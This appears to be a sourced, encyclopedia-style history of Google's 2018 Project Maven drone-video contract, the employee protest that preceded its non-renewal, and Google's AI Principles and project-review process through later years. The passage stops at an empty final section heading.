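# Google's Project Maven Protest and AI Principles of 2018

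## Project Maven and Google's contract, 2017 to early 2018

In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone video. Google let the contract run out and promised not to build AI for weapons, then withdrew the promise in February 2025. People still argue over what the protest achieved, and have argued more since Google agreed in 2026 to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Google did not give way to an open letter from close to 600 employees.

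Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, on 26 April 2017. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work gave the team the narrow first task of fielding software to take over some of the watching of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

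The military was recording far more drone video than it could watch. Gregory Allen (2017), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of what a single drone recorded, and that nobody ever looked at most of the footage. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. The video could be very useful when someone did watch it. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, told a 2017 conference that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

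The other reason was China. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, told The Wire China that the idea grew out of the "Breakfast Club", a group of defense and intelligence officials who met to work out how the US could keep its technological edge. Work believed that China had spent ten years studying American weaknesses. He thought nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the US ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to do so next. Maven started in the Middle East and Africa mainly because American drones were already collecting data there.

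These two reasons are in tension. Clearing a backlog of video is nearly clerical, but to Work, staying ahead of China meant building machines that find targets and eventually machines that fight. Google later described its own part only in terms of the backlog.

The team started with six members, none of them an AI expert, and Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million. Shanahan was the project's public face, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that a colleague of Cukor's had paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object came into view. The demonstration was crude, but it won Work over.

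### From a labelled image to a strike

Maven began with object detection, software that finds and labels things in an image or video frame. Cukor said in the summer of 2017 that the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The software had to recognise cars, buildings and people, among other things. Two years later The Intercept was still trying to get the full list of classes.

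The software learns from still drone images in which people have marked the objects by hand. Allen reported that Maven's labellers had marked more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team wanted a million by the end of January. The team needed so many because a truck filmed from high overhead looks little like the same truck filmed low and from the side. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and Manson found that they were inconsistent and sometimes so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then turned to commercial labelling firms.

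The next step is to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The network produces a prediction for each image. The training software compares that prediction with the human label and adjusts the values to reduce the error, repeating this until the network does reasonably well on images outside the training set. Training requires clusters of graphics processors. The Pentagon had none suited to the job, so Maven's team built its own.

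The trained model then runs over the drone video frame by frame. When something in a frame resembles one of the model's classes, the software marks and names it, and can raise an alert. Early versions did this badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks flickered on and off because the model handled each frame separately and would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Tracking, which links a car in one frame to the same car in the previous one, is a further, more consequential step. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the article by Conger and Cameron that first made Google's role public, already described Maven as a way to follow individuals as they moved to and from different locations.

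An analyst looks at each flag and decides whether it matters. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work this way. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Sources who knew the programme told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that the algorithms did not choose targets or order strikes but did help analysts narrow their focus on potential targets.

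In that last part, a flag from the software can contribute to a decision to kill someone. The software directs the analyst's attention, the analyst forms a view of what a person on the screen is doing, and a commander acts on the analyst's report. Allen, who admired the project, wrote that the stakes are low when the software counts cars, but that the same surveillance can help determine whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be open to attack. By the time Google's role came out, the Pentagon had already said that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against ISIS in the Middle East, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018).

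Accounts differ on how much the early software helped. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, and Allen wrote that month that users strongly praised them. Manson's account, based on hundreds of interviews, is much less favorable. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later resumed using it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, Kraus notes, more than half of the detections were wrong. Manson's account deserves more weight because Allen was writing within weeks of the launch.

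### The contract and what it was worth

Cukor's first choice was DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, but he could not get a reply. He also tried Google Brain, the company's own deep-learning research group, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was eager for customers, agreed to work with him.

Google won the work in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google contracted through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia, rather than directly with the Pentagon, which concealed its involvement. The contract was for 18 months, so Google later gave March 2019 as the end date.

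Google's own figures for the contract's value differed. After the news broke, Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, had told colleagues at the time of the deal that the total was $25 to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Her email appears in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The remainder presumably went to ECS and other contractors. Greene may have been counting only the money the Pentagon had committed so far, though that is a guess. Either way, $9 million was less than Google expected to earn.

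Black also wrote that as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". These words better fit the Pentagon's budget for Maven across all its contractors than Google's expected revenue, which is how The Intercept read them. The Intercept (2019) later wrote of a potential $250 million annual contract. The sums for Maven are consistent with a programme-wide budget: about $70 million by the end of 2017, another $100 million that the Pentagon added in the spring of 2018, and a request to Congress for $250 million for the whole of Maven in fiscal 2021. Google could hope for a large share of that budget, but Black did not write that it would get all of it.

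Google stood to gain more from Pentagon cloud work than from Maven itself. Black told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to a memo she had sent on 13 September about moving the Defense Department "aggressively to the cloud". The day before, the Pentagon had announced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, which VentureBeat (2018) described as a ten-year, $10 billion plan to move much of the military's data to a commercial cloud provider. The Intercept did not have the memo but inferred that Black meant JEDI, and the dates strongly support that inference. Manson has since said that even Amazon and Microsoft treated Maven as a step toward a big Pentagon cloud contract.

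Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services fit for secret data, but Conger and Cameron pointed out that Google did not. Black reported that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". The $15 million Maven contract meant little to Google compared with credentials that would help it compete for the $10 billion JEDI contract, although the company withdrew from the JEDI bidding later in 2018.

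### Keeping it quiet

The agreement barred press releases unless both sides consented, and Black assured colleagues that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval. She knew that journalists could request the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. In another email, she planned a call "to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar".

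"It's so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN!" wrote Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, in an email that SiliconANGLE (2018) quoted. But she told Scott Frohman, who ran defense and intelligence sales, to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to Business Insider. Li wrote that weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and that the story would be "red meat to the media". She and Greene had spent 2017 presenting Google Cloud as a champion of "Humanistic AI", and she wanted to protect that image. In the leaked passages, she worries about publicity and not about the work itself, though these are fragments of a longer exchange.

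Black thought that some publicity might help Google. She warned that the deal "will eventually get out" and suggested releasing it on the company's own terms. Google announced nothing. In late February 2018, news of the project spread on an internal mailing list and angered some employees. Conger and Cameron published the story in Gizmodo on 6 March.

### The public account and the internal record

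A Google spokesperson that day described the work as a pilot in which the company supplied "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help the military recognise objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's software library for machine learning, and its APIs are the commands programmers use to work with it. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

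The claim about unclassified data is plausible, given that Google had no cloud product for secret material. The description of the work as TensorFlow is much less convincing, because anyone can download TensorFlow for free. The Pentagon was paying $15 million for engineers, and an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes some of their work. In October 2017, Shanahan visited Google to meet 50 members of the Maven team. The following week, on 27 October, a group from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product and begin testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers were working with the military on the user interface. The core technology was detection, classification and "(limited) tracking", and the team was already considering "more challenging use-cases" that the customer had raised.

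According to Manson, Cukor expected Google to provide detection algorithms and what she calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would combine the detections with other intelligence. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the map's central feature, a white dot that an operator could click on to take a coordinate and target it. Manson's main source for Cukor's hopes is Cukor himself, years afterwards, but emails from Google's side are consistent with his account. According to Quartz's summary of Gizmodo's reporting, managers had pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building to see everything associated with it, and watch vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time.

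Google never delivered the map. But according to Kraus, its algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and a startup, Xnor.ai, then kept them running until Apple bought the company in early 2020.

The phrase "non-offensive uses only" was a promise about how the military would use the software, but Google Cloud conceded in a later statement that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. This is evidence of the Pentagon's intentions, not of what Google knew, and Manson also found that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in Maven's internal discussions. Google's tools probably had no part in the strikes of late 2017, since the analysts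 at Beale were not due to start testing them until June 2018. The public record does not show whether a Google detection ever led to a particular strike. When The Intercept asked for the documents on Google's part in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all.

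## The employee protest and Google's decision not to renew, 2018

A few engineers at Google knew about Maven months before everyone else. Laura Nolan, who led a team in Dublin that looked after part of the company's cloud infrastructure, told Internet Health Report (2022) that she learned of it in late 2017. A colleague in San Francisco warned her that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. She asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, and he said it was for Maven. Nolan took her objections to nearly every senior person she could reach. Several senior engineers were also raising concerns, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article that draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees.

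Most of the staff found out about Maven in late February 2018, after the engineer Liz Fong-Jones wrote about it on an internal blog. Conger and Cameron reported that some employees were outraged, while others said that it raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and became one of the protest's main organisers, thought that silence would set a precedent. In an article that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that if the company could do this without any internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

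After the Gizmodo story of 6 March, Diane Greene defended the contract to staff, assuring them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". At one of Google's weekly all-hands meetings that month, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that Maven was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told her that being able to ask the question there gave her a powerful voice. Kowitt writes that this answer would have been enough at some companies, but not at Google.

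### The 2018 letter

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai became public on 4 April, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 85,050 employees at the end of March, so about 3.6% of the workforce had signed. Gizmodo put the count at nearly 4,000 (4.7%) in mid-May. By 1 June it was more than 4,600 (5.4%), according to *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (Firstpost, 2018), a Reuters story. These percentages are slightly too low because Alphabet's headcount includes people at its other companies.

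The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* gives the full text.

The signers granted that Greene's assurances ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help fly drones and launch weapons, so they did not accept "non-offensive" as a safeguard. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, and they called helping with military surveillance, and potentially with killing, unacceptable.

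The rest of the letter is about Google's interests. The signers warned that the public already feared biased and weaponised AI, that Google was struggling to keep people's trust, and that Maven would place it alongside Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They expected the contract to irreparably damage the brand and Google's "ability to compete for talent". Some defenders had pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. The signers replied that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its direct reach into billions of lives made it different.

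The argument about later uses is the strongest. It does not depend on facts about Maven that ordinary employees could not check, and Google Cloud's later concession about downstream uses supports it. But it covers too much. Armies also use spreadsheets and email, and the letter does not define "warfare technology" in a way that would separate those from a targeting system. The warning that Google would struggle to recruit talent was partly a threat, because the people who gave it could make it come true.

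### The debates and the resignations

Google's management tried to resolve the dispute through discussion. In April, Greene told a town hall that the company was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without any. She promised no further work of this kind until the principles existed, according to Fortune (2018), which relayed a report in Defense One. The company held three town halls on the ethics of AI, and Gizmodo reported that some sessions included speakers on both sides.

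The organisers kept up the protest, making sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting, keeping a tally of people who quit over it, handing out stickers and filling the company's internal meme page with jokes about it. More than 700 employees joined an online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, Firstpost reported, and some were planning a public rally in San Francisco in July to coincide with a Google conference. Outside the company, the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition in April that also called on IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work.

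On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal drone work, and others that Google should do no military work at all. Several complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. One realised they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith, and asked, "why am I still here?" Another said leaving was the strongest statement they could make.

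Tyler Breisacher, a software engineer who resigned on 20 April after more than six years at Google, had been thinking of leaving long before he heard of Maven. He told Business Insider that, as a gay man, he was disheartened when Google sponsored the Conservative Political Action Conference and when YouTube was slow to deal with its flagging of LGBT videos as inappropriate. Maven finally prompted him to go. The resignations are therefore good evidence of a wider loss of trust in management, but somewhat weaker evidence of opposition to Maven alone.

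Nolan objected more specifically to the planned surveillance tool, which she told Internet Health Report would show who visited whose house. She thought such surveillance did harm even if nobody fired a missile, and cited a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people watched by drones were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals. Nolan left after the May group, when Google's new AI Principles convinced her that the company still wanted surveillance work.

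### The academics' letter

More than 90 academics released an open letter in support of the employees on the day the resignations became public, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified before the United Nations on autonomous weapons, were among those who wrote it, as was Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control hosts the text and signatures on its site as *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had advised Google co-founder Larry Page in graduate school. One signer listed his job as senior imagery analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

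The academics knew more about how drone strikes work than the employees' letter showed. They objected to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because their pattern of behaviour looks suspicious from the air, without knowing that they did anything. They said such strikes were legally doubtful and open to bias, most notoriously in the practice of counting all adult men as militants. Better image analysis would not fix that, because a strike can still kill a civilian even if the detector is always right that the figure on the screen is a man.

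The academics also expected the human analyst's role to shrink. As commanders came to trust the software, they would be tempted to weaken or drop human review, and the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. The academics wrote that it was then "a short step" to drones that kill without supervision. That was a forecast, and it depended heavily on the step being short. They also worried that Google might combine its users' personal data with military surveillance, which was more speculative still, and they cited no evidence that anyone had proposed it. These worries explain why they demanded a ban on military use of personal data and support for a treaty against autonomous weapons, neither of which the employees had asked for.

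### The case for taking part

Google's main defence was that people reviewed what the software flagged. In April a spokesperson added that the software was "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. The Center for Public Integrity quoted a former employee who thought that colleagues had heard "drones" and "machine learning" and assumed the project involved targeted killing. That view has some merit, since nobody has shown that Maven's software chose a target in 2018. But human review was the Pentagon's practice, and Google could not enforce it. Human review also does little to catch what the software fails to flag.

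The claim about saving lives is worth considering because the strikes were going to happen with or without Google, and an analyst with better tools might notice a family in a building that a tired one would miss. But this depends on the software being good, and its early record in Somalia is not encouraging. Faster analysis could also lead to more strikes, so deaths might not fall even if each strike involved fewer mistakes.

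Others argued that technology companies owe something to a democratic government and its soldiers. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that the country would be in trouble if big tech turned its back on the Defense Department, and Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote of a duty to equip people the country sends into danger. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) quote both in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that working with the military gave his company a say in how the military used new technology. The title of CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), a commentary published three weeks after Google's decision, states a milder version of this view.

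This is a good argument against the word "ever" in the employees' letter, because if every careful company refuses all military work for good, careless ones will do it. It is a weaker defence of Maven. Elected governments decide whether to fly drones, but they do not conscript software engineers, and suppliers turn down contracts all the time. Google had also hidden the deal from the public and most of its own staff, which weakens any appeal to a democratic mandate. As Kowitt notes, appeals to "our" military did not always persuade a workforce spread across the world.

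Finally, Google said it was only supplying open-source software, which the military could have used anyway. But the Pentagon was also paying for Google's engineers. A better form of the argument is that another contractor would take over if Google left. This turned out to be right, and it limits what the protest could do for people living under drones, but it does not give any particular engineer a reason to do the work.

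### How widely people shared the objection

About 95% of Alphabet's employees never signed the letter, and we can't infer their views from that. The CSET study is the best attempt to measure opinion in the field, though it came two years later and covered the whole industry. Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to identify people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed a random sample of about 4,000 between March and May 2020 and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4%.

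Of the 140 who answered a general question about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter felt negative. In an experiment in the same study, each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it. The share willing was 86% for a US disaster-relief project that used machine learning to predict extreme weather and 42% for augmented-reality headsets meant to make US soldiers more effective in battle.

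Only 19 people read about the US battlefield contract, so 42% means eight of them. Aiken and colleagues warn that people who replied may have had different attitudes from those who did not, and they call the results a first step. (In their introduction, they also link a staff walkout to Maven, apparently mistaking the November 2018 walkout over sexual harassment for a Maven protest.) However, a larger survey by the RAND Corporation had results in the same direction. It covered 1,178 software engineers in 2020 and 2021, and at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*.

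The signers who wanted no military work at all were probably a minority of their profession, but unease about weapons was common. Signature counts may understate that unease, because in the CSET experiment most people who disliked a project said they would avoid working on it, and very few considered public protest or resignation.

### What non-renewal meant

Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June at the cloud division's weekly staff meeting. She told staff, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract", and "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google kept working on Maven until March 2019. The Intercept reported that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

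In 2019 The Intercept obtained an email to staff from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker confirmed that Google would not renew the contract, but wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform". He specified that this meant the basic computing service, not Google's AI products, and said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Walker did not name the company, but it may have been Xnor.ai, the startup that Kraus says kept Google's algorithms running.

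The Intercept called this a hedge, which seems fair. Renting out servers is very different from writing detection software, and Google could say it had kept its word about the contract. But some of Maven would keep running on Google's machines, and employees who thought Google was leaving the project entirely had reason to feel misled.

### Whether the protest caused the decision

The most direct evidence comes from Greene. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) repeats Gizmodo's report that she told staff at the meeting that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. The remark is second-hand, and Greene was speaking to staff who were glad to hear it. But the admission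 was awkward for her, since the government cloud business was her own project.

The timing supports her. In mid-May Google was still defending Maven, and Gizmodo's reporters thought the pressure had achieved little. Less than three weeks later, the company decided not to renew the contract. Google had a commercial reason to stay, because executives saw Maven as the way into far larger contracts. They may have hoped to save those by giving up a small one. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), the Bend Bulletin's reprint of the New York Times report, describes business-minded officials who feared that Google would lose other Pentagon work because of the protests. If that was the reason, the protest still forced the choice.

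Pichai later played down the employees' influence. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference, and said that he had listened to the people who work on AI. The New York Times had reported that many of Google's top AI researchers were among the worried, so listening to them meant listening to many of the objectors, and his remarks did not fully deny the employees' influence.

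It also suggests where the employees' leverage came from. As Business Insider pointed out, a dozen resignations could not disrupt a company of some 80,000 people. But losing scarce researchers, failing to hire new ones, or getting bad press could hurt Google badly. The Intercept published the leaked emails about Google's hopes for Maven on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. The effect of the petition is hard to separate from that of the coverage, since people inside Google were supplying both. Together, the petition and the coverage very probably caused the decision.

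### Maven after Google

The Pentagon soon replaced Google. Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that took its place, according to OODA Loop, while The Next Web reports that Palantir took over Maven. Both can be right, since Maven always had several contractors. Palantir became the most important of them as the main builder of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for that system to about $1.3 billion. The Next Web puts Palantir's "Maven investment" at $13 billion, ten times as much, but that figure either measures something else or is a mistake.

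By 2026 the military was using Maven in the way the protesters had feared. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

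## The AI Principles from publication in 2018 to revision in 2025

Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. The protest probably explains the timing, but Google says in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had been working on an ethical charter since 2017. Pichai did not mention Maven in his post on Google's blog. He called the Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

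### What Google promised

Pichai set out seven objectives. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google would make it available for uses that fit these aims. Most of these commitments are loosely worded. For example, Google "will seek to avoid" unjust impacts and will offer "appropriate opportunities" for feedback and appeal. The first objective does include a test. Google will proceed only where it believes the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.

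Many AI tools can do both good and harm, so Pichai listed four factors for judging them:

- the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one
- whether it is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have a significant impact
- whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom system

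He then named four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaks international norms, and anything whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help. Neither list includes intelligence analysis, which was Maven's purpose.

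### The wording of the exclusions

The weapons pledge covers weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". The word "principal" allows a system that mainly does something else, even if it sometimes helps to kill someone. "Implementation" is stricter, because it lets a reviewer consider how a customer uses the product as well as what Google intended. "Directly" must exclude some of the steps between a computer and an injury, but Pichai did not specify which. Because the pledge concerns injury to people, software for shooting down drones or jamming radar might be allowed. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thought "principal purpose" limited the ban on weapons as well as the ban on other technologies, and found it unclear which weapons Google was giving up.

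Google's executives made the pledge sound like a flat ban, although the clause itself is not one. Pichai wrote that the company was "not developing AI for use in weapons", and Greene wrote on Google's blog that it would not support AI for "weaponized systems".

The exclusion of "overall harm" rules out almost nothing, because it lets Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The first objective already sets this test. A reviewer could use it to approve a targeting system by counting as a benefit the bystanders whom more accurate aim would spare.

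The surveillance clause depends on "internationally accepted norms", but states dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance, as Peter Asaro pointed out to Gizmodo in *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*. Google later ran into the same difficulty, and its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) acknowledged that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance. With help from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy on human rights, Google settled on four minimum requirements: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. These are serious requirements, but Google was still only piloting them four years after it published the clause, and it illustrated them with an easy case, a satellite dataset of land cover.

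### Whether Maven would have passed

The case for allowing Maven under the weapons pledge is that its software only labelled objects, and people made every decision that led to a strike. On this view, the software's main purpose was to save analysts' time, and any help with a strike was indirect.

The argument that the pledge ruled out Google's object detection relies on the word "implementation". The Pentagon had already said that analysts used Maven for strikes on ISIS, and an attacker has to find a person before attacking them. If a military uses a detector mainly to find targets, the detector directly helps the attack even though people make the later decisions, just as a rifle scope directly helps a shooter who still has to pull the trigger. Still, the pledge probably allowed the object detection that Google delivered, and probably ruled out the targeting map that Cukor wanted.

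Maven does worse on the four factors. Software that detects trucks so that analysts can count them can also be used to target them, and its use in a war zone has a significant impact. Google's engineers were also doing custom work, since they were designing an interface for this customer. Only the uniqueness factor favours Maven, because TensorFlow was free and other contractors could do the job. But Pichai didn't weight the factors or set a passing score, so a reviewer who found three against Maven and one in its favour would still have to decide whether the project was acceptable.

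A Google representative told The Verge, for *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, that the company would likely not have joined Maven if the Principles had existed. The work was for "non-offensive purposes", so the Principles might have allowed it, but it was uncomfortably close to what they prohibited. Google was therefore relying more on caution than on the text of the Principles, and it could become less cautious without changing them. It also completed the rest of the contract, in a way that Greene called "consistent with our AI principles", which is hard to justify if Maven would have failed under those Principles.

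Some employees asked whether the Principles would prevent another project like Maven. One told Gizmodo that they were "a hollow PR statement". Another thought they were a good start.

### Who reviewed projects, and what they refused

In December 2018 Kent Walker described the review system on Google's blog. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Any team could ask for advice. Reviewers identified which principles applied, weighed benefits against harms, and recommended tests or changes. They treated past decisions as precedents, a practice that Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law.

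Google had carried out more than 100 reviews by then, and its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) put the first year's total in the hundreds. Google reported hundreds more for 2022 alone. Reviewers approved most projects that year, provided the teams adopted their suggestions. LaMDA, an early chatbot model, went through eleven reviews.

In 2018 Google decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. It later released a much narrower tool for recognising celebrities, after BSR had assessed the risks to human rights. Google explained in 2020 that its reviewers had let researchers publish a paper on imitating voices but had refused to release text-to-speech models as open source because people could use them for deepfakes. Google Cloud also turned down a customer who wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice. Andrew Moore, who led the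 division's AI work, told Fortune (2022) that the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

The best-documented refusal involved a financial firm that asked Google Cloud in September 2020 for AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google thought credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee also stopped all similar deals until Google could solve the problem, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report.

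Refusals like this gave up possible revenue, so the reviews were more than a formality. But the refusals concerned lending, faces and voices, so they are weak evidence of how the reviewers would treat a military customer. In a military case that leaked, the reviewers let Maven's next contractor use Google Cloud.

### The JEDI withdrawal

On Monday 8 October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's big cloud contract. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* noted that bids were due that Friday. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with the AI Principles and because parts of the work were beyond its government certifications.

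The second reason might have been enough on its own, because Google could not yet do all the work and, as the trade publication DCD explained, the Pentagon wanted one supplier for nearly all its cloud computing. The first reason is more interesting because JEDI was mostly not an AI project. Google would have supplied computing power for whatever the military chose to run over ten years, and nobody could review those uses in advance. In June, Google had told The Verge that it would pursue the parts of the contract that fitted the Principles, but it could not bid for only those parts because the whole contract would go to a single winner.

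The Tech Workers Coalition credited "sustained" pressure from workers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*. That pressure probably mattered, since DCD reported that Google was divided over the Principles, with senior officials pushing for military contracts. But Google had not given up on the Pentagon. Edwards (2018) reported that Aileen Black said that week that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to several cloud providers. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI, and in December 2022 it split the replacement among four companies, including Google. The Principles may have tipped the decision in 2018, but Google was already badly placed to win.

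### The advisory council

The people who decided these cases all worked for Google. Walker had promised an outside group in December 2018, and *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the eight members of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. They included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker said the council would offer perspectives and gave it no power to stop a project.

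Two of the appointments were controversial. MIT Technology Review called Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, a contentious choice after Maven. Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, provoked much more anger. Thousands of employees signed a letter calling for her removal and describing her as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew.

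Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to his post, it said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". The employees had asked it only to remove one member. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, and in 2020 it began quarterly meetings with academics and nonprofit leaders. The meetings may have been useful, but they gave outsiders no authority over what Google built.

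### Vagueness, enforcement and "ethics washing"

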